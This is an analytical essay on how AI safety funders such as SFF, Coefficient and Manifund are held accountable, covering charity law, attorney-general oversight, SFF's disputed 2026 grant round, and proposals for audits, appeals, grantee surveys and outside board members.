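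Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has even fewer duties, because it is an LLC within a company, not a charity. No 5% rule applies to it. Such a rule would require it to give about $3.5 billion a year at the offer price, nearly twice what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic has promised not to spend the money on lobbying, but it could legally do so if it dropped that promise.

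The Straits Times reports that Anthropic plans to publish an account of its progress towards its mission. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law already requires it to give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. That statement doesn't have to list grants, and the shareholders may not mind if the fund gives slowly.

### Who enforces the rules?

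The IRS expected about 134,000 foundation returns for 2025, and several hundred thousand from other nonprofits. It can't investigate each one closely, so it relies heavily on what organisations report about themselves. Foundations must also send a copy of their return to a state attorney general if state law requires it or the attorney general asks for it.

State attorneys general oversee charitable assets on the public's behalf, and OpenAI's restructuring shows how much they can demand. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have sued to stop the restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to sue, in return for conditions on the restructuring.

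Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required OpenAI's nonprofit to keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of major changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured similar protections and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

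The condition on the independence of the nonprofit's board was weaker. Within a year, at least two of its directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be people who weren't on the company's board. The two boards can therefore still be almost identical.

These conditions go much further than a normal check for theft or fraud. They meet Bovens's definition of accountability because the attorneys general can question OpenAI and take it to court. But they deal far more with control of the company than with giving, and the foundation's $25 billion commitment still has no timetable. An ordinary resident who thinks the foundation gives too little, or to the wrong causes, normally can't sue and can only ask an attorney general to act.

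In England and Wales, the Charity Commission combines several of these roles. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, it opened a statutory inquiry into the charity Effective Ventures because FTX's charitable arm had been a major donor. The Commission said at the time that it had no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but that the charity's assets might be at risk. It examined whether the trustees were protecting those assets and how they handled conflicts of interest. One trustee, Nick Beckstead, had run the FTX Future Fund, and another, William MacAskill, had advised it.

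The Commission eventually found that the trustees had acted quickly and appropriately to protect the charity after the collapse, which is useful for the charity's other donors to know. The Commission didn't assess whether the projects that Effective Ventures housed had spent FTX's money on anything worthwhile.

Almost everywhere, the law restricts a foundation's dealings with insiders more tightly than its choice of research to fund. A foundation that spends $10 million on a research programme that every expert considers hopeless has probably broken no rule, provided that the work is genuine research. But it does break a rule if it sells the donor's daughter a car for $10,000, even if the price is fair. Officials can recognise a sale to an insider much more reliably than a bad research agenda, so the distinction has a practical basis, even though it looks absurd if the rules are meant to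 make philanthropy effective.

Letting officials judge the merits of grants would also be dangerous in a field where funders pay people to criticise government policy. The Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism in 2026, and it would have had a say in which AI safety research grants were taxed if the IRS could tax grants for being foolish.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest proposed change would have raised foundations' taxes without requiring them to explain anything. Foundations pay a 1.39% tax on their net investment income, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the rate to 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. A foundation of that size with $500 million in net investment income would have paid $50 million instead of about $7 million. The Senate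 removed the increase before the bill became law.

Rules for donor-advised funds have been pending for much longer. In November 2023 the IRS (2023) proposed regulations on taxable payments from these funds. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026), they would define who counts as a donor or adviser and which payments trigger a tax. In May 2026 the council, an association of grantmakers, was still asking the government to finish them. The regulations would make the limits clearer, but would not set a payout deadline or require funds to disclose which donor recommended a grant.

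The government's 2025–2026 work plan includes these regulations, along with possible new rules on expenditure responsibility and on where the public can inspect nonprofits' documents (KPMG, 2025). All three appear under "deregulation and burden reduction", so they are more likely to simplify funders' duties than to add to them.

In April 2026 the Treasury announced a plan to revise the annual return for public charities, which could give outsiders more information. The revisions would focus on government money and fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that may have no legal status of its own. The National Law Review's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention* says the concern is that sponsorship can obscure who controls a project's money. Small AI safety projects often begin this way, and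 a grant to one may appear in public filings only under the sponsor's name. The return will not change until the Treasury has proposed detailed regulations and taken public comments.

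## Which voluntary checks exist, and which are missing?

The law lets funders decide which research deserves money, so anyone who wants to question those decisions depends on checks that funders accept voluntarily. Most existing checks let people see a decision but give them no power over it.

| Check | Who can see what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Published grant lists | Anyone can see who got how much | Bad publicity, if somebody reads the list |
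| Written reasons | Anyone, for the few grants that funders still explain | Better-informed criticism |
| Manifund's proposals and comments | Anyone can see the plan and the objections to it | Donors can hold back |
| Trace | Anyone can see many funders' grants in one database | Nothing directly |
| Outside advisers | Advisers see applications; the public may see the advisers' names | The funder can follow the advice or ignore it |
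| Matching pledges | Other donors see the group's appeal for money | The group gets no match if nobody else gives |
| Competing funders | Each sees its own applications and hears about others | Applicants, evaluators and donors can go elsewhere |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes more than most funders. It named nine of the twelve evaluators for its 2025 round, while the other three chose to stay anonymous. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Jaan Tallinn paid for, so a donor who thinks Tallinn stopped too early can use them to give more.

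Written reasons now come mostly from individuals. Mowshowitz publishes his opinions of groups that he assessed for SFF and corrects errors that they report. He also removes any group that asks, so his list is useful for finding good projects but can't serve as a record of bad ones.

On Manifund, a rejected applicant can take a complaint directly to other donors. Manifund's *Connor Axiotes* lists a project from PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, with the line "SFF main round did us dirty!", referring to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A related site, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications in July 2026. It reported that reviewers had endorsed 91 of them, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. These figures show rejected applicants that they may have been refused only because the money ran out.

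Manifund's *Trace* compiles grant data from public sources, so readers can easily see how much a group gets from each funder. But it can't show what funders have not published. It estimates that AISTOF, the fund for urgent grants, has given $47 million in total, but itemises only 9% of that.

Matching pledges are an unusual check because their consequence is automatic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced them in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF might promise $2 for every $1 that a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. A group that can't persuade any other donors gets nothing from the pledge, although persuading donors is a separate skill and success at it is weak evidence of research quality.

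### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's main round of 2026 put several of these checks under strain, and insiders criticised it in public while it was still running.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected six evaluators to distribute $10–20 million through its Main Track, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. It expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to have three evaluators and $2–4 million each. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, explains that the Freedom Track was for work against concentrations of authority and the Fairness Track was for using AI to empower the disempowered. Shapira was a Main Track evaluator and was urging people to apply before the April deadline.

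The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as funders of a round in late 2023. Manifund nevertheless describes the round in which Moskovitz joined Tallinn as the first SFF round with more than one funder.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) administers the process. A template for SFC's grant letters describes the money as coming from Tallinn and passing through the company. SFC can therefore hold up a grant by declining to handle it, even if the evaluators want it and a funder is willing to pay for it.

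About 200 proposals reached the evaluators, up from about 120 in 2025. In the post *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Main Track evaluator complains that the work took much longer than the promised 30 hours. At one stage, evaluators had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The writer thought they had not read any application in full. Colleagues also had trouble with the curves that determine grant sizes. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of them after the writer objected. Even so, the writer guessed that SFF's decisions achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

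A second evaluator, possibly the one with the $1.7 million curves, thought the curves made more sense in context but endorsed the whole post. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) also found the specific criticisms valid but remained positive about SFF overall.

SFC corrected the writer in the comments, saying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and skim the rest. It had also checked its edit log after the writer complained of lost work, and it admitted that one note had reverted to an older version and three had lost text. So public criticism made SFC answer, at least about the software.

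The more serious dispute was about which grants SFC would handle. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC can object to a grant when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. A panel of nine outside organisations gave SFC opinions on proposals where this was disputed. Those that agreed to be named included FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

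SFC first told evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It later corrected this, saying that the panel's opinions were never binding and that its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion. On 9 September Ashkie wrote that the process had caused "backlash from some Evaluators", delayed decisions, and left some recommended applications without a grant through SFC. The company also said that it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

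SFF announced the results on 30 September. Three days later, it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose public statements it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". He had already received a Speculation Grant but would get nothing more. According to Manifund, by 15 October Tallinn was funding $34.10 million of the revised total and Moskovitz $29.03 million, across 115 grants.

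| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Simulated average evaluator | none | $10.40m |
| **Total** | **$14–28m** | **$63.13m** |

SFF normally exceeded its estimated totals. According to its announcements, at least seven of eleven rounds between 2019 and 2024 distributed more than their upper estimates, including one in 2023 that distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. But the Freedom Track was a surprise because it received almost eight times its upper estimate. No applicant lost out by choosing the wrong track, because every eligible application went to all three. However, someone with a good project on freedom might have seen the $2–4 million estimate and decided not to apply.

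### What could each party find out and contest?

Tallinn and Moskovitz could see everything, including each panel member's answers, and could change any amount or pay a group by another route.

Evaluators could read the applications and one another's notes, and SFC typically told them how many panel members were for and against a grant. They could argue in meetings, and two complained in public. But the second evaluator said SFF had suggested waiting to write about their greatest concern until it settled its policy in September. SFF may have wanted to avoid an argument about rules that were still changing, but criticism is most useful before the rules are final.

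SFC let panel members comment on proposals without other applicants learning what each had said, so that they could speak freely. The funders can still see their comments, though, and a grantee has more reason to worry about its funder than about a fellow applicant. The Center for AI Safety has a further tie to Tallinn, since Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) describes him as a member of the center's board.

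Applicants had the fewest ways to check the process. SFC's account of the panel describes no way for them to see the opinions about their own proposal or correct mistakes in them. The public could see the final amounts and most of the evaluators' names, but a grant that SFC blocked would presumably never appear on the list. Readers learned of the withdrawn grant only because SFF announced it. Announcing it was more open than quietly deleting the entry, but it also publicly condemned a named person who had no established way to appeal.

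### A random audit

An audit could settle some arguments that now depend on hand-picked successes and failures. Suppose an independent auditor checks a random 30 of the 232 grants that Coefficient's two funds list for 2025, and finds that 6 failed. The best estimate would then be that 20% of the 232 grants, or about 46, failed.

A sample of 30 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 39%, or from about 18 failed grants to 90. That calculation treats the list as endless, but the auditor has already checked 13% of it. To correct for this approximately, multiply the distance from 20% to each end of the interval by

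√((232 − 30) / (232 − 1)) ≈ 0.94.

The interval shrinks to roughly 8.5–37%, which is still too wide to distinguish a careful funder from a fairly careless one.

The auditor also has to define failure before reviewing the grants. A 20% failure rate might be acceptable if failure means that the grantee didn't do the work or did it badly. If failure means that the grant had no large effect on AI safety, 20% would be far better than expected, because a hits-based funder expects most of its grants to fail in that sense.

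For the same reason, the audit can't measure how much good the fund did. Suppose three of the 232 grants produced nearly all of its value. A sample of 30 would have a 66% chance of missing all three, (202 × 201 × 200) / (232 × 231 × 230), so the auditor would usually see none of the fund's main successes. The sample could also miss large grants. FAR.AI's $28.7 million was about 7% of the money these funds list for 2025, but it would have had only a 13% chance of selection. An auditor could do better by examining every grant above, say, $10 million and sampling the rest.

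An audit is much better at checking the funder's conduct. It can check whether the investigator disclosed a friendship with the applicant, whether the file contains the references that the write-up mentions, and whether the forecasts were accurate. For example, if investigators had given each of 30 grantees an 80% chance of hiring the staff they planned, about 24 should have managed it. If only 15 did, bad luck would be a poor explanation unless the same event had disrupted hiring for all of them.

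The auditor would also affect grants that were not selected. An investigator responsible for ten of the 232 grants would have about a 76% chance that at least one would be selected. Because the investigator wouldn't know which, they would have a reason to keep all ten files in order.

The US National Science Foundation already invites groups of outside experts, called Committees of Visitors, to read a sample of files on funded and rejected proposals and report on how its programmes reached their decisions. Including rejected proposals is important because a funder's worst mistake may be turning a project down.

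At 40 hours per grant and $150 an hour, auditing 30 grants would cost $180,000, about 0.04% of the $409 million in the two funds, plus the grantees' time. Cost is therefore a weak objection. A stronger one is that grantmakers who expect an audit will choose projects that look respectable on paper, which hits-based giving tries to avoid. The auditor can reduce this danger by judging whether the reasoning was honest and complete, and letting the funder decide how much risk to take. The funder also has to promise in advance to publish the overall result, or it could publish only the good audits.

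### Reasons, appeals and surveys

ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists several general reasons for rejecting the other 612. Some ideas were good but too hard to evaluate properly, some involved complicated conflicts of interest, and others didn't suit the programme or its budget. Applicants can't tell from this list which reason applied to them, although someone rejected because of the budget should try elsewhere and someone with a weak idea should perhaps stop.

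The US National Institutes of Health sends applicants their reviewers' written criticisms. Even two sentences of criticism would help, and writing 612 of these at ten minutes each would take 102 hours. The best objection to publishing reasons for refusals is that "we doubted this person's judgement" could harm someone's reputation for years. Funders could send individual reasons privately and publish only how many applications they refused for each kind of reason. That would protect applicants, but outsiders would have to trust the counts.

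Appeals should correct flawed reviews rather than give every unhappy applicant a second chance. The National Institutes of Health accepts appeals about bias, conflicts of interest, missing expertise or factual errors that could have changed the result, but not about differences of scientific opinion. SFF could have used that rule for the proposals that SFC blocked. Applicants could then have corrected the panel's misunderstandings of their work, and funders could still have refused work they understood but disliked.

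A funder needs money in reserve to pay for successful appeals. Holding back 2% of SFF's round would have reserved about $1.26 million, enough for two grants of average size. Without a reserve, a funder may have to take money from another grantee. San Francisco's Human Rights Commission announced awards for 44 organisations in June 2025 and withdrew them all in July after complaints that its scoring was unfair, according to KALW's *San Francisco said it would award millions in grants* (2025). The reversal was easier because the city had not yet paid anyone, but it left 44 groups without money they had been told to expect. Such delay and uncertainty are the best objection to appeals, especially for small projects that can't wait.

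Applicants for public money can sometimes challenge funding decisions in court. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled research grants at the University of California after what the university's lawyers described as keyword searches for terms such as "climate change". A judge ordered the government to reinstate the grants because it had probably discriminated against the researchers' perceived viewpoints, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the government's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*). The First Amendment doesn't restrict private donors this way, so SFF could lawfully withdraw a grant because of the recipient's opinions. A donor who couldn't do so would have much less freedom to choose causes.

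Public funders must also release records that private funders can withhold. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages that an advocacy group obtained through a freedom of information request. In one, an official working at the NSF wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants to end. The government had blacked out the list, so even a legal right to records did not secure full disclosure. Nobody outside SFF has a comparable right to the messages behind its blocked grants.

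Surveys of grantees are easier to arrange. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, confidentially surveys the grantees of many foundations and compares the results. Such a survey probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, a trivial sum for Coefficient but a lot for a fund like Manifund that moves $8 million a year. The main difficulty is keeping answers anonymous, because a funder with eight grantees can often guess who wrote an angry answer about a delayed renewal, and grantees know this. Several funders could pool their surveys and publish results only for larger groups of grantees.

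A survey of current grantees should also include rejected applicants and evaluators, because many of the people a funder treated worst never got a grant. *SFF is very suboptimal* predicts that at least three of the other five Main Track evaluators would report a negative experience overall, which SFF could test by emailing all five. SFC said it planned to collect feedback and conduct interviews as the round ended.

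### Misconduct, boards and secret work

A researcher who discovers that their employer has misused a grant may be the only person able to tell the funder, and may lose their job for it. US law protects employees of organisations with federal grants from retaliation if they report gross mismanagement of the money. A private funder could copy part of this by banning retaliation in its grant agreements and paying an outside firm to receive complaints. The firm's service might cost a few thousand dollars a year, though one serious investigation could cost far more.

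False accusations are the best reason for caution. In a small field, a funder that stopped paying because of an anonymous message could destroy an innocent group. The investigator therefore needs to hear both sides before the funder acts, unless money is disappearing in the meantime. The GTR fund in Berlin has already supported whistleblower protection elsewhere, through The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps people who work for AI companies.

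Outside board members could ask questions that staff are afraid to ask. The Gates Foundation, previously governed only by its founders and Warren Buffett, added several in 2022. Manifund lists two people on SFC's board, and the donors hold half the seats on Coefficient's board. Even at $50,000 a year each, two outside members would cost Coefficient about 0.01% of the AI safety money it expects to commit in 2026.

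Donors usually choose the board and can put their money elsewhere if it annoys them. An outside member who serves a fixed term and can publish a dissent has some protection against the donors' control over appointments, but nothing stops donors from moving money they still own. Such a board can therefore expose a bad decision more easily than it can prevent one.

Confidential review of non-public work has a precedent in JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances whom the US government has long used to review classified research. Two expert reviewers working for ten days each at $2,000 a day would cost $40,000, or 0.8% of a $5 million grant. The best objection is still the risk of a leak. The funder can let the grantee veto a reviewer for a stated reason but should make the final choice, because a grantee that chooses its own reviewer can choose someone who already admires its work.

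SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI laboratories, aimed at problems such as systems escaping their test environments. Tallinn is contributing at least $5 million. A funder willing to pay for this at AI companies could also afford a much cheaper inspection of its own secret grants, which need less scrutiny because a poor grant is far less dangerous than an unsafe AI model.

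### Do more funders mean more accountability?

Lightcone Commons is the clearest example of competition addressing complaints about a funder. SFF's critics complained that applications were long and that evaluators had to look at everything. Lightcone's application has four questions, and its evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Tallinn and Moskovitz both pay for its first round, so they can compare it with SFF and move their money to whichever works better.

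The SFF and Lightcone programmes aren't independent, however. Mowshowitz has evaluated for SFF four times and now evaluates for Lightcone. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 428* that he would help SFF in 2026, and he is also on Lightcone's list. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone, has helped distribute more than $150 million through SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other programmes.

Similar ties connect other funders. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both paid into the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now manages. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a joint call with Macroscopic for about $10 million of projects on countries other than the US and China. Applicants can reach both funders with one application that takes under an hour, and the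 call lists what the funders want and what they won't fund. But applicants also lose the second decision they might have had if the funders had assessed them separately.

Suppose thirteen funders each judge the same project, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. The average of their judgements is then only as reliable as the average from about 1.9 independent funders (13 / (1 + 12 × 0.5)). With 26 funders, this rises to just 1.93. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it is near 0.5, recruiting one evaluator who thinks differently would help more than opening another ten funds that consult the same people.

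Funders also divide up the groups they support. *SFF is very suboptimal* notes that Good Ventures is often happy for flexible funders to avoid groups it fully funds and support those it can't or won't fund. This saves money, but the largest grants may get no second opinion. If Coefficient fully funds a group and other funders step back, an outsider can't tell from their absence what they think of the group.

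Two funders that share evaluators will tend to make the same mistakes, even if their money comes from different people. If they share a donor instead, they may correct each other's mistakes but give a grantee little protection against that donor. Moskovitz paid for 46% of SFF's 2026 round, so SFF would not be fully independent of him for a group that had angered him and lost Coefficient's support. Tallinn could still fund the group's grant, which is better than having nowhere else to apply.

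New donors can partly avoid both problems. Lightcone allows funders to bring their own evaluators, so an Anthropic employee could add a new opinion as well as money by bringing an economist or a security engineer from outside the field. A donor who followed the existing evaluators would mostly make the same grants larger.
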